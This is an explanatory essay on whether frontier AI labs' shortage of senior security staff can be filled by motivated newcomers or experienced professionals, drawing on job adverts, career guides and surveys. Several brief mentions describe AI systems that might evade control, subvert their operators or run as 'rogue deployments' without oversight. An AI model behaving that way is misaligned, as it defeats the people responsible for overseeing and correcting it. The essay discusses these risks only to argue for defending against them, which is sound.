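# The shortage of senior security experts for AI labs, and whether motivated newcomers can fill it

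## The security jobs AI labs need to fill, and what makes them senior

Information security, or infosec, is the work of protecting information and computer systems from unauthorised access, change or theft. This work is harder for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, than for most firms, because some of their potential attackers work for governments. Since 2019, people in AI safety and in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, have argued that the labs lack security staff who can resist such attackers. They have urged members of their community to fill these jobs.

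The community is mostly young, but the scarcest jobs call for years of experience. In this debate, a senior security professional is someone who can lead the work without supervision, judge trade-offs and direct others. A junior entrant has less than about three years in security and still needs someone to check their work. People disagree about whether juniors can become senior soon enough to matter, or whether the labs should recruit people who are already senior.

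### What the labs hold, and who wants it

The asset that causes most worry is the model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them has the model without the monitoring and limits that the lab puts around it. A thief might use an exotic method, such as reading secrets from the physical behaviour of a chip, or an employee might simply copy files to a personal account. *AI security*, a 2026 guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, gives both examples.

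Labs also need to protect their techniques, which sit in code, documents, conversations and people's heads and so can't be locked in one server. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, counts 44 ways these techniques could leak. Stealing techniques or weights differs from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Distillation produces an imitation, whereas a thief with the weights has the original model. Six Chinese firms have drawn billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models this way, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026).

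A state attacker is a hacking or espionage group with a government's money and staff. It can search for software flaws that nobody else knows about, bribe an employee, or tamper with a supplier's equipment, and it can wait a year for results. In RAND's 2024 report on model weights, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below level 3. That is enough to keep out criminal gangs, but it won't reliably stop skilled government hackers.

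For the top two levels of protection for techniques, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielded and isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff, and limits on where researchers may travel and whom they may talk to. They add that labs might not be able to do some of this without government help. Few people outside defence and intelligence have run anything similar, which is one reason staffing is hard.

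### Why effective altruists took an interest

Many effective altruists came to see advanced AI as a global catastrophic risk, and the movement supplied many of the early recruits to AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such a catastrophe. Security matters to that work because the precautions a model's makers take do much less good if a careless or hostile group can steal the model. 80,000 Hours adds that rival powers can't trust a treaty on AI unless somebody can secure and check the hardware it covers.

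Effective altruists also tend to treat career choice as one of the main ways to do good, so they responded to the staffing gap by steering people into security jobs. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser started the discussion in 2019 with a post describing the kind of "security officer" they had in mind. The steering continues, and Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a job at an organisation called Security Level 5, designing data centres that can withstand attacks by nation-states.

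### Four jobs

The **head of security** answers for the company's whole defence, and much of the job is deciding which risks to accept. Suppose a research team wants to train on rented servers whose operator hasn't finished its security checks, and waiting would delay the work by six weeks. The head of security has to decide whether to allow it and defend that decision to the chief executive. The closest job the labs advertise is Anthropic's *Head of Security Risk*, at least one rank below the top, whose holder runs the process by which company leaders accept or refuse risks. Anthropic wants experience with quantitative methods such as Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates a risk by running many random trials. A course can teach the method, but choosing the inputs is harder because it requires judging whose assurances to believe and how much delay colleagues will tolerate before they start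 working around the rules. People learn that judgement by allowing or refusing risks and dealing with the results, which may take years to appear.

**Incident responder.** An incident responder finds, contains and removes an intruder during an attack. The hardest task is choosing when to cut the intruder off. Acting too early reveals that someone is watching, and the intruder may switch to a hidden second way in, while waiting too long gives them time to take the data. Anthropic advertises for an *Incident Manager* to take command during security incidents, often "with incomplete information". Teams rehearse, usually in tabletop exercises where staff talk through an imagined attack, but everyone taking part knows there is an attack to deal with. On an ordinary night most alerts turn out to be harmless, and it takes long experience with such alerts to recognise the one that isn't.

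A **hardware security specialist** protects chips, servers and data centres from tampering and leakage. One task is to judge whether a new server design is fit to enter the data centre, and to give managers the evidence they need to decide whether to launch or wait. In OpenAI's *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware*, the work includes secure boot, where a machine checks the signature on its start-up software before running it, and attestation, where the machine proves to others what software it is running. If testing turns up a debugging port that a factory worker could misuse, whether to hold back ten thousand machines depends on how factories, repair depots and suppliers really behave. A hobbyist can learn a fair amount of hardware hacking at home on a cheap circuit board, so this skill is more open to outsiders than it looks, but hobbyists don't have a fleet of machines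 to secure. Anthropic's *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) has to make sure that every flaw found is removed from the machines in use and never comes back, which means months of pressing other teams and outside vendors.

**Counterintelligence or insider-risk expert.** Counterintelligence means detecting and stopping spies, including employees whom a foreign service has recruited or planted. Interviews show the skill best. For example, an investigator may have to find out why an engineer downloaded files that the job doesn't require. The engineer may be careless, about to join a competitor, or acting under threat from a foreign government. A false accusation can ruin a career and make other employees afraid to speak up, and a clumsy question can alert a real spy. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* role combines such interviews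 with the analysis of computer logs. Real cases are rare and confidential, so outsiders have little to study, and beginners mostly learn by working alongside someone experienced. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, so the role matters against weak attackers too.

### A suspected theft, hour by hour

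Anthropic divides incident handling into detection, triage, containment, remediation and a review afterwards. A hypothetical case shows where a junior fits into the early stages.

At 2.10 on a Sunday morning, a monitoring system raises an alert. An automated account that normally tests small parts of a model has read every file of the lab's newest model, and the machine it used is sending encrypted data to an unfamiliar address outside the company. The junior analyst on watch can easily take the first steps, which are to find out who owns the account, check whether anyone scheduled a job for that hour, measure the outgoing traffic and save the logs. The analyst can also phone the incident commander, and shouldn't need permission to do so.

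No scheduled job explains the transfer. The model weights total one terabyte and the data is leaving at 100 megabytes a second, so the full set will be gone in a little under three hours. By the time the incident commander has logged in, forty minutes have passed and about a quarter of the data has left. A junior can do this arithmetic, but the commander has to decide whether to declare an incident of the highest severity, because that means waking the chief executive and the lawyers. If the team does this for every odd transfer, people will stop answering their phones.

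The commander then has to choose between cutting the connection and watching a little longer. Responders to ordinary espionage sometimes wait, to map all of the intruder's ways in before closing them together. When the intruder is copying model weights, there is more reason to cut the connection immediately, since nobody can recall a copy once it is complete. The commander cuts it at 2.52. A junior could have done the same if a written playbook covered exactly this case and gave the analyst on watch that authority, but a junior can't safely judge that the playbook is wrong in a particular incident.

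The intruder may hold other accounts. The surest remedy is to shut down the whole computing cluster, but that would halt an expensive training run and perhaps the service to customers. This larger decision goes to the head of security, who freezes all access to the weights, keeps the service running, and tells the chief executive what risk remains.

By four o'clock the team can see from the logs that someone got the account's password from a researcher's laptop. The researcher may be a thief, or may have opened a malicious attachment last month. The insider-risk investigator and a lawyer decide who may know of the suspicion, and whether to speak to the researcher before or after taking the laptop. A junior can fetch door records when asked, but must not do what a helpful newcomer might and send the researcher a friendly message asking what happened.

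The team can't call the intruder contained until it knows whether anything remains in the servers' firmware, the low-level software that survives when engineers wipe the disks. The junior copies the firmware from two hundred machines, compares it with the manufacturer's signed versions, and finds two machines that don't match. The hardware specialist has to decide whether the mismatch comes from an implant or a late update, and whether to return the machines to service or shred them.

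The junior in this story worked hard all night and was clearly useful. But someone senior made every decision that would be hard to reverse, and with no one senior to phone, the junior's work would have achieved nothing.

### What the labs ask for

The labs' job adverts roughly show how much experience they think such decisions need. The table covers the posts already described and OpenAI's *Global Detection and Response Lead*, who runs monitoring and incident response across the company and must build a programme that can withstand "tier-1 adversaries".

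| Lab and post | Experience | Also wanted | Base pay (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Head of Security Risk | 15+ years in security or risk management, at least 5–7 of them leading people | Has built or greatly expanded a risk programme at a fast-growing technology company | 345,000–410,000 |
| OpenAI, Global Detection and Response Lead | 10+ years in cybersecurity | Top Secret clearance, or willingness and eligibility to get one | 347,000–490,000 |
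| Anthropic, Insider Risk Investigator | 8+ years in insider risk, investigations or similar; 5+ years of investigative interviews | Handles sensitive cases with minimal oversight | 245,000–305,000 |
| OpenAI, hardware security engineer | 7+ years hands-on, or exceptional accomplishments that show equivalent expertise | Has shipped or secured real hardware | 230,000–385,000 |

Job adverts describe ideal candidates, as the labs partly acknowledge. Anthropic encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every qualification, and OpenAI's phrase about exceptional accomplishments could allow for a prodigy. Adverts also don't show how long a post has been empty or how many good people applied, so the table is evidence of what the labs want but little evidence of how scarce such people are. The Head of Security Risk advert dates from early 2026 and may have closed since.

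Some posts require less experience. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* is open to mid-level candidates with five years of experience. Three years of software engineering may be enough for Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*, which lists security experience only as "a plus". A good programmer who is new to security could therefore get the job, and would then help lead incident response and take turns on call. For the insider-risk post, Anthropic explicitly states that candidates don't need to have worked in AI.

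Effective Altruism's job board lists the same post, under the title *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical and Human Intelligence*. One of its tags is for building skills and career capital, meaning the skills, credentials and contacts from one job that make later work more useful. That tag is odd for a job that calls for eight years of experience.

### Three different shortages

People who say AI security is short of talent may mean it has too few people, too few senior people, or too few senior people who care about catastrophic risk. An 80,000 Hours guide makes all three claims: the field is short of people "across the board", most acutely in a handful of specialisms; it has "far more junior than senior talent"; and far fewer security professionals focus on worst-case scenarios than on modest harms. These shortages call for different remedies.

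If the labs simply lack people, every competent newcomer helps, and the sensible policy is to train as many as possible.

If AI labs lack senior people, newcomers help only later and may get in the way at first. The limit is supervision capacity, the number of juniors an organisation's senior staff can train and check without their own work suffering. If a team has four seniors who can each supervise two juniors, the first eight juniors add to what the team can do, but a ninth takes senior time away from decisions such as whether to cut a connection. RAND's 2014 study of the cybersecurity labour market distinguished a shortage at the top of the profession from a shortage of numbers, well before AI labs were hiring on this scale.

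A shortage of senior people who care about catastrophic risk is the hardest kind to establish, because it also requires showing that this concern changes how someone does the job. If it does, there are two ways to get such people: training young people from the community and waiting for them to gain experience, or persuading established professionals to move into work on risks from advanced AI. The case for seeking these experienced converts depends on how many would move if asked. If concern makes little difference to the work, a lab can hire the best investigator or hardware engineer it can afford, and has no special reason to prefer the community's young members.

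## The case for training motivated newcomers

Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser started the discussion with *Information security careers for GCR reduction*, which asked people already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) to consider a career in security. They posted it on 20 June 2019 on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main online discussion board. Both worked on such risks at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, but they weren't writing on its behalf. Open Philanthropy had been trying for over a year to hire a security expert, without success.

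### The argument, premise by premise

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected governments and other well-funded groups to attack the leading AI projects with growing skill as AI improved. A successful theft might let a reckless or malicious group be the first to deploy a very powerful system. Theft could also speed up a race between projects, because a company with a comfortable lead is more likely to spend months on safety checks if its leaders trust that nobody will steal the technology in the meantime. They saw a similar problem in biosecurity, where a researcher who lists the gaps in a country's defences against a pathogen to help close them also gives a weapons programme useful information.

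By the ratings that Faisal relays, OpenAI and Anthropic are still vulnerable to such attackers, so this premise has held up well.

The next premise is that experienced experts have better offers. Senior security people, including candidates for Open Philanthropy's own job, repeatedly told Zabel and Muehlhauser that it was a "seller's market". A talented expert could earn a six- or seven-figure salary running a large team on interesting problems at a big technology company. A job with a small nonprofit would bring less prestige and career capital, and might not match any title that a later employer would recognise, which puts off cautious candidates. The market for senior people has since tightened. The Star's *One job that is growing in the AI era* (2026) quotes Austin Cowan, who recruits security executives for very large companies and now sees the kind of vacancy that used to come up once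 a year every week.

In February 2018, Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time expert to work out which security measures were feasible for its grantees and how far they would deter attackers, help put the measures in place, and build up a field of security experts concerned with catastrophic risk. Sixteen months later it had hired nobody. The job market was only part of the reason. Zabel and Muehlhauser write that Open Philanthropy knew too little about security to attract and judge candidates easily, and that it was wary of giving a stranger access to sensitive information and to knowledge of its grantees' weak points. It also worried that grantees would feel obliged to work with someone their funder had hired, even if they had misgivings. These problems are much smaller for an AI lab with an established security team, so the failed search is better evidence about funders and small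 nonprofits than about labs.

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected people motivated by catastrophic risk to be less bothered by the low prestige of these jobs, since they would have come for the purpose of the work. They might also put more effort than a conventional hire would into resisting state attackers and into the problems specific to very powerful AI. They might bring habits common in effective altruism, such as making numerical predictions and checking how often they come true. Zabel and Muehlhauser also thought that such a person on a lab's security team could add to the demand inside the company for work on accidents as well as on misuse.

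Lastly, people who train but never find a security job at an AI lab still end up in a well-paid profession with interesting work and plenty of openings. The plan needs this fallback because it asks people to spend years preparing for a job that may not exist.

Taken together, the argument asks for less than it seems to. Zabel and Muehlhauser put the demand in 2019 at only about 3 to 15 people, so the plan could succeed even if most of those who tried it gave up. Their test of a recruit's value was whether the recruit would do better than whoever would otherwise have the job. If the post would otherwise stay empty, that is an easy test to pass, at least for someone competent. (An incompetent security officer can be worse than none, because colleagues will put secrets into systems that they wrongly believe to be safe.)

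### The "security officer"

One reader, who had hired security consultants a couple of times, doubted that hiring was so hard and had found it challenging, but no more so than other hiring. The reader said that someone who could secure an ordinary cloud server was available, perhaps for $200 an hour or more, and asked whether the real difficulty was finding people who could invent new cryptography.

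Zabel and Muehlhauser's side replied that cryptographic invention might sometimes be useful, but that the main job was closer to what some organisations call a "security officer". This person would work out who might attack and how, including states that had targeted the organisation specifically. The officer would then design partly custom systems to counter those threats, ask staff how much inconvenience they could tolerate, and train them. The officer might also need to secure an unusual cloud set-up, but could hand that work to a contractor.

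Open Philanthropy had tried a few consultants, but they hadn't met the need. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave two reasons why the role was unusual. Most security jobs protect a single organisation, whereas this one would serve a funder and several grantees with quite different needs, and it had been hard to find experienced people who readily adapted standard security thinking to unusual threats.

Suppose six academics are studying countermeasures to engineered viruses, each on a laptop belonging to a different university. A consultant can encrypt their shared drive in a day or two, but only someone who understands the research would see that one table in a draft would help an attacker and should never have been typed up. That person also has to persuade the academics to accept a rule that slows down their work, and then notice three months later that they have stopped following it.

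That is senior work, and a small grantee would have nobody to supervise a beginner. A newcomer who set out in 2019 to become a security officer would therefore have needed years in other jobs first.

### What Zabel and Muehlhauser were unsure about

Zabel and Muehlhauser expected the training to be "very challenging", and didn't know what it would involve or how many of those who tried would succeed. They called themselves "especially wary of making strong recommendations". Their best guess was that people should train in a top industry team, or perhaps in government, but people they had consulted disagreed about this. They advised against switching careers for anyone who couldn't accept the risk of finding no directly relevant job within a couple of years.

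Readers asked them what they meant by "challenging". They mainly meant that the work is technically hard, and to a lesser degree that it involves long periods of secrecy and an unusually broad mix of talents. Asked whether the warning was closer to "this isn't for you if you struggled with maths at school" or to a demand for very rare ability, they chose the former. They thought the path was most promising for people who already had a technical background and could learn security fairly quickly, a description that fits a 28-year-old software engineer much better than a 20-year-old philosophy student.

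Some people had already advised against this career, mostly because they doubted there would be many high-impact jobs. Someone replied in the comments that there would probably be fewer such jobs than in AI policy, but they expected so few suitable candidates that there would still be more jobs than people to fill them.

One reader, a Google employee, wrote that the post had led them to apply for a six-month internal rotation as a security engineer, starting the following Tuesday. Another reader later asked how the move had turned out, but the thread has no answer.

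### From a tentative post to a priority path

The next influential post appeared on 2 May 2022. Jeffrey Ladish, who then worked on security at Anthropic, and Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance, presented it as a follow-up to the 2019 post. They wrote mostly about the threat and little about staffing, but they widened the set of organisations that would need security people, since attackers might also target suppliers of chips and software, or AI governance researchers who seemed to know something about systems in development. Ladish and Heim also wanted people in other AI safety jobs to learn some security skills, and they promised a second post on how to build a career working on the problem.

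Zabel and Muehlhauser's warning about governance researchers has proved sound. Stan (2026), in *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says*, reports that Proofpoint, a security company, found a China-aligned group impersonating a former White House official and an Anthropic employee to steal AI policy experts' logins. Small policy organisations rarely have a security team, so they resemble the employers Zabel and Muehlhauser had in mind much more than the big labs do.

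The labs had hardly begun hiring when the 2022 post came out. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recalls that Anthropic's security team at the time was Ladish and Ben Mann, both part-time. Ladish was also trying to find more people for the field, and remembers thinking that they were badly off track.

The 2019 post had mentioned that 80,000 Hours staff were considering research into the path. In April 2023, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* ranked it among the highest-impact careers they had studied. People at key organisations, especially AI labs, had often told 80,000 Hours that these jobs were very important and hard to fill, and many of those organisations wanted recruits who cared about reducing the risk of catastrophe. 80,000 Hours also thought the path was underrated, so each talented entrant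 could add a lot. It repeated the point that people who found no such job would still have valuable skills, citing a US government projection that jobs for information security analysts would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031.

The labs' statements to 80,000 Hours are useful evidence because they come from employers other than Open Philanthropy, which partly offsets the weakness of relying on a single failed search. The projection is much weaker support because it covers ordinary analysts across the whole economy and doesn't show whether an analyst can become the person a lab is struggling to find. 80,000 Hours warned that the path requires some technical knack and that people who wouldn't enjoy the work shouldn't enter it.

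### The forecast, and the jobs that exist now

In 2019, organisations wanted 3 to 15 security experts in roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought it more likely than not that this number would pass 25 within ten years. They also thought it at least "plausible" that it would pass 75 if AI projects grew and attacks on them became much more intense and sophisticated. The prediction of more than 25 already looks right.

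How right Zabel and Muehlhauser were depends on which roles count. Ladish reported in February 2024 that Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-timers to "a few dozen" people in two years and would soon double. If everyone on that team counts, a single lab had probably passed 25 five years early, and the planned doubling would have brought it close to 75. But many people on a lab's security team do work that any large company needs, such as managing laptops and passwords. Zabel and Muehlhauser were counting roles focused on catastrophic risk, so a strict reader would leave many of those people out.

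Counting job adverts gives a much bigger number. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analysed three years of AI safety and security postings on the 80,000 Hours job board, up to March 2026. The board had tagged 683 of them as needing information security skills. Of these, 314 were at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, where security was the most common skill and appeared in nearly half of the postings.

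Zurek's count of 683 isn comparable with the forecast of 75, because it covers adverts over three years, whereas the forecast was about the number of people wanted at one time. An employer may post the same job twice or hire several people from one advert, and we can't tell from an advert whether anyone took the job. The tags don't indicate seniority either. About a third of the security postings also carried the software engineering tag, so many may be engineering jobs with a security side. Of 349 leadership postings of all kinds, only 6%, or about 21, carried the security tag. Zurek expects the board to miss many senior posts, because organisations often fill them without advertising.

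The closest match to what Zabel and Muehlhauser were predicting is an estimate by staff at their old employer. In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Chaver estimates that the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time people work on neglected security problems that bear on existential risk. The estimate excludes vacancies, but demand can hardly be lower than the number of people already doing the job. On this narrow count, demand has passed 25, and whether it has passed 75 depends on how many more people the organisations would hire if they could.

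So the jobs do exist, which sceptics had doubted. This strengthens the case for training newcomers only if the jobs are hard to fill with other candidates.

### Can newcomers become the missing experts?

The weakest step in the argument is the move from experts being unwilling to newcomers being able. Even if every experienced candidate turned Open Philanthropy down, beginners might not be able to grow into the role. Enough of them would have to reach a senior level in time and still want the job when they got there. Zabel and Muehlhauser offered no estimate of either, and acknowledged that they had none for the number who would succeed.

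The result is very sensitive to the rates at which newcomers advance and then choose the posts that need filling. Suppose 200 people take the advice. If half of them get a security job, half of those become senior, and half of the seniors choose an obscure post at a nonprofit, the plan produces 25 people, just enough to meet the lower forecast. If each rate is a third instead, it produces about seven. Seven would have helped in 2019, when demand might have been as low as three, but would fall well short of demand now. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

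Anthropic's 2026 advert *Security Engineer Lead* lists a minimum of eight years of security engineering and two years of managing or technically leading a team. The Google employee who started a rotation in June 2019 would have about seven and a half years of experience today, even with an unbroken career in security. Someone who began a computer science degree that summer would have about three and a half. Zabel and Muehlhauser were looking ten years ahead, so this doesn't refute them, but almost nobody who took their advice could yet hold the jobs that were hardest to fill.

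A more awkward problem is that newcomers will be in a seller's market too once they have trained. After eight years, a newcomer is an experienced expert and receives the same offers that drew the other experts away from Open Philanthropy. The argument relies on motivation lasting through those years, through promotions and perhaps a mortgage. A good fallback career makes the advice safe for the individual, but it is also the easiest way for the plan to lose people, and the post stays empty even if those who leave are happy.

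Zabel and Muehlhauser's claim for motivated people was also narrow. They compared someone who cares about catastrophic risk with another candidate of *similar experience and talent*. Between those two, it is reasonable to prefer the one who thinks about state attackers unprompted. Their 2019 post doesn't settle whether a lab should choose a motivated beginner over an uninterested veteran.

Experts have started to join the labs. Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team by early 2024, had long experience at Google, the sort of employer that was supposed to outbid everyone else. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have been recruiting from the intelligence services. Pay is no longer much of an obstacle, since Anthropic offers $320,000 to $405,000 for the Security Engineer Lead, and working at a famous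 AI company doesn't hurt an expert's prestige. The premise that experts will turn these jobs down fit a small funder's experience in 2018, but it no longer fits the largest labs.

Both companies have recruited some experts, but not necessarily enough, and both remain vulnerable. Staffing is only part of the reason. Ladish guessed that protection against the most capable states would cost a lab about a third of its budget, and doubted that any company would spend that much while its rivals didn't. If Ladish is right, a lab could hire all the security engineers it wanted and still be vulnerable to theft.

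The argument for newcomers began with small organisations that need someone with both security skill and an understanding of catastrophic risk, and it is now strongest there. Even there, money may matter less than it did. In its 2026 guide, 80,000 Hours was surprised to find that nonprofits and small companies can offer salaries comparable to those of other security jobs. It also now says that security professionals can learn what they need to know about AI much more easily than newcomers can learn security. One commenter under the 2019 post suspected something similar, and proposed that the community also try to get experienced security people to care about catastrophic risk.

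## The case for recruiting people who are already senior

The commenter who made that proposal under Zabel and Muehlhauser's post had done a little security work, spent time with security people at college and once tried to hire a security officer. They called their own claims "bold, unsubstantiated". The main one was that people who choose security as a career may find it much harder to become good at it than people who choose machine learning (ML). The commenter's acquaintances in security also seemed to share a mindset that was hard to describe. The commenter therefore suggested approaching people already well advanced in security, but thought encouraging newcomers was worthwhile too.

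One plausible reason for the difference between the two fields is how quickly people learn whether their work succeeded. An ML student who changes a small model can see within the hour whether its test score has improved. A defender who leaves a gap may see no sign of an attack for three years, and may never find out whether nobody attacked or the attacker was careful. But the commenter's evidence was weak. People may choose security at college because they already think that way, which doesn't show that others can't learn to.

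The commenter also thought the difficulty grew with the breadth of the job. Someone might become good at securing web browsers and still have trouble applying those lessons to biosecurity. This is also a problem for the commenter's own proposal, because an experienced browser specialist might have the same trouble at an AI lab. The case for recruiting such people depends on AI security being similar enough to their current work.

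### The community's age

A reader on the EA Forum told Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote 80,000 Hours' 2023 review of security careers, that they suspected effective altruism needed more "head of security" people. Such a person could tell a chief executive that stealing all of the company's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000, choose policies that staff wouldn't find too annoying, and hire others who really understand security. Bloomfield agreed, saying that this ability tends to belong to senior people, and that the whole industry has too few of them. Bloomfield added that the problem was especially hard for effective altruists because they tend to be younger and early or midway through their careers.

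Bloomfield's review nonetheless encouraged beginners. It said that they could enter security without a degree, perhaps through an IT help desk, and that a security mindset was a sign of a good fit but not required to start. The review's editor told the same reader that organisations would need security expertise "at a variety of levels". It is consistent to believe that senior people are scarce and that beginners should start now, provided the beginners have time to become senior.

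If the whole industry is short of senior people, recruiting them also hurts the employers they leave. A lab that hires the head of security from a group of hospitals leaves the hospitals looking for a replacement. Someone who thinks the theft of a very powerful model would be far worse than a hospital breach can still favour the move. But recruitment only moves senior people between employers, and the industry gets more of them only by training juniors.

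### What 80,000 Hours advises now

In 2023, 80,000 Hours asked for little more than a technical knack. Its 2026 guide calls AI security a "much better fit" for people who already have security experience, because the security half is harder to learn. The AI knowledge is mostly conceptual, and people can teach it to themselves. Learning to see a system the way an attacker does takes time and practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend that time. The commenter in 2019 had wondered whether a career in security could produce the right mindset at all, whereas 80,000 Hours thinks people can develop it with time.

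According to the guide, most leaders in AI safety know a lot about AI but have little hands-on security experience, and some don't realise when their ideas overlap with existing security work. A recruit who knows only AI can't point out the overlap.

In June 2026, 80,000 Hours worded its headline recommendation in two ways, one recommending the career to anyone well suited to it and the other to people with security experience. The practical difference is small, since the "much better fit" remark also appears alongside the broader wording. But a student who reads only the headline would be encouraged by the broader version and discouraged by the other.

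Demand is most acute, according to 80,000 Hours, in three specialisms:

- infrastructure security, which protects the servers and networks on which models train and run
- verification, which means checking that companies or countries keep to agreed limits on how they use AI chips
- hardware security

80,000 Hours also lists the rare person who combines deep security experience with a real understanding of modern ML systems. It considers anyone who fits one of these descriptions "closer to qualified than almost anyone being trained from scratch". It also values management experience, because someone who can direct the field's many juniors well gets a lot done. Recruiting senior people can therefore help beginners by giving them more supervisors.

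80,000 Hours tells experienced people to start applying for jobs immediately, since they may get hired faster than they expect. Conferences, a week-long bootcamp and research fellowships for professionals are optional. For early-career readers, it suggests quickly becoming expert in one narrow subject, such as a particular method of hardware verification or a technique within AI control (ways of getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to subvert its operators). They can also join a competitive AI fellowship such as MATS, or work for a leading academic or research group.

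That is sensible advice for getting into research. Some of these subjects are so new that nobody has ten years' experience in them, so a bright newcomer can catch up with the experts. It is much less clear that the advice leads to the posts labs find hardest to fill. A year spent on one verification method won't teach anyone when to cut off an intruder. 80,000 Hours also warns that colleagues in AI security may have no security background, and says people should be comfortable working without much feedback. An experienced engineer can manage with little feedback, but a beginner needs it to learn.

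The advice has changed since 2023 partly because its subject has changed. Bloomfield was writing about any organisation working on important problems, including small nonprofits that need one person to look after laptops, cloud accounts and passwords. The 2026 guide is about AI, and emphasises state attackers and AI systems that might evade control. Someone could accept both pieces of advice without changing their mind about beginners.

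### Chaver's survey

In a survey from the winter of 2025–26, Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), tried to find out where the field lacked people. Chaver identified the main kinds of security work that bear on catastrophic risk, looked for the neglected ones, and asked what skills they required. The shortlist covers protecting models from theft and tampering, controlling who may use them for dangerous purposes, verifying how people use computing power, using AI workers that may be untrustworthy, and dealing with "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs without oversight.

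For each problem, Chaver listed the organisations working on it and estimated how many people at each one contributed. The ranges for the shortlist add up to 88 to 150 people, which fits Chaver's overall figure of about 120. Since Chaver puts the full-time equivalent at 40 to 60, the average contributor spends between a third and a half of their time on these problems. The estimate for rogue deployments is one to five people. Chaver estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure, which is one reason it isn't on the shortlist.

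These numbers are rough. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow", gives the conclusions as personal opinion, and thinks the count probably missed independent and non-public research. Labs have good reasons to keep their defences secret, so the count may be least accurate for the labs themselves. The count also doesn't sort contributors by experience. The survey shows that few people do this work, but the claim that the work needs senior people rests on Chaver's judgement.

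Chaver thinks the shortlist most needs three kinds of people. The first are mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, national security or "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud data centres. The second are people who have worked in depth on ML systems, especially their infrastructure and hardware, and the third are people who can write standards or persuade governments and industry to adopt them. Many security techniques already exist, which favours people who have used them. Chaver's example of training that Coefficient Giving would like to fund is teaching security engineers about AI risk, the reverse of what Zabel and Muehlhauser had proposed.

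Some of the labs' own adverts require more than "mid-career" experience. An engineer with eight years' experience could apply for Anthropic's insider-risk post, but the company wants 15 years in a Head of Security Risk. Recruiting from frontier labs also adds nobody to the labs' own security staff. Chaver wants some of these people for outside organisations, which develop protections that labs may need later and have to know what a lab could realistically adopt. That is a good reason for an engineer to leave a lab, but it makes the lab's staffing problem slightly worse.

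The small size of the field is the best argument for recruitment. Roughly five million people work in cybersecurity worldwide. If one in 100,000 of them moved into this work full-time, the field would gain 50 people, about as much labour as Chaver thinks the whole shortlist now gets. Training 50 senior people from scratch could mean starting with several hundred beginners and waiting most of a decade. Most of the five million have never defended anything against a state or worked in a large data centre. But if only one in a hundred has a suitable background, there are still 50,000 candidates, and recruiting 50 would require one in a thousand of them to say yes.

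### Programmes for experienced people

Heron, an organisation that advises security professionals on moving into AI security, runs a fellowship based on the idea that AI is easier to learn than security. Effective Altruism's listing for the *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes four months of remote research in small teams with expert advisers, for 8 to 30 hours a week. Applicants need no AI experience, but a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography is essential. Fellows receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete, so the programme suits people who are keeping their jobs. A second listing, *AI Security Fellowship*, has the same application form and a deadline one week later, but describes security experience as a priority. An AI wrote both descriptions, so the softer wording may not reflect a change of policy.

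Four months at those hours comes to about 140 to 520 hours, in which Heron expects people who may be new to AI to produce a publishable result, a prototype or a technical report. Several lab posts require eight years of full-time work, which is more than 14,000 hours. This crude comparison gives some idea of how large the organisers think the difference is. It is hard to tell whether they are right, because the fellows recruited around the new year should have finished by the summer of 2026, but Heron doesn't appear to have published what they produced or where they went next.

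Coefficient Giving is spending more per person. Its *Navigators Incubator* pays people for six months to two years to study a neglected problem and plan an organisation or team to work on it, preferably one that could grow to $10 million or more. It aims to match each participant's current salary, up to a cap. The first cohort is for AI security. Applicants need a background in something like national security, a frontier lab, security at a hyperscaler or ML security research, or exceptional ability in a relevant field. Having thought deeply about existential risk is a "nice to have". Coefficient Giving, whose failed search lay behind the 2019 appeal to newcomers, now puts a security background ahead of concern about existential risk.

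Coefficient Giving's stated reason is that most people working on catastrophic AI risk lack the security experience to deal with these problems. Its view matters because it is a funder that knows the community well, but it isn't independent support for Chaver, because the incubator uses Chaver's shortlist. 80,000 Hours sends its readers to both Heron and the incubator. These groups may agree partly because they talk to each other, and none of them has yet published a comparison between converts and the newcomers whom the community trained.

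### How much AI does a security expert need to learn?

All of this depends on experienced people learning about AI quickly. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a post on the EA Forum, optimistically suggests that mid-career professionals could learn what they need about AI safety from perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop. But the post is mainly about communications, operations and management, where the work involves fairly little AI.

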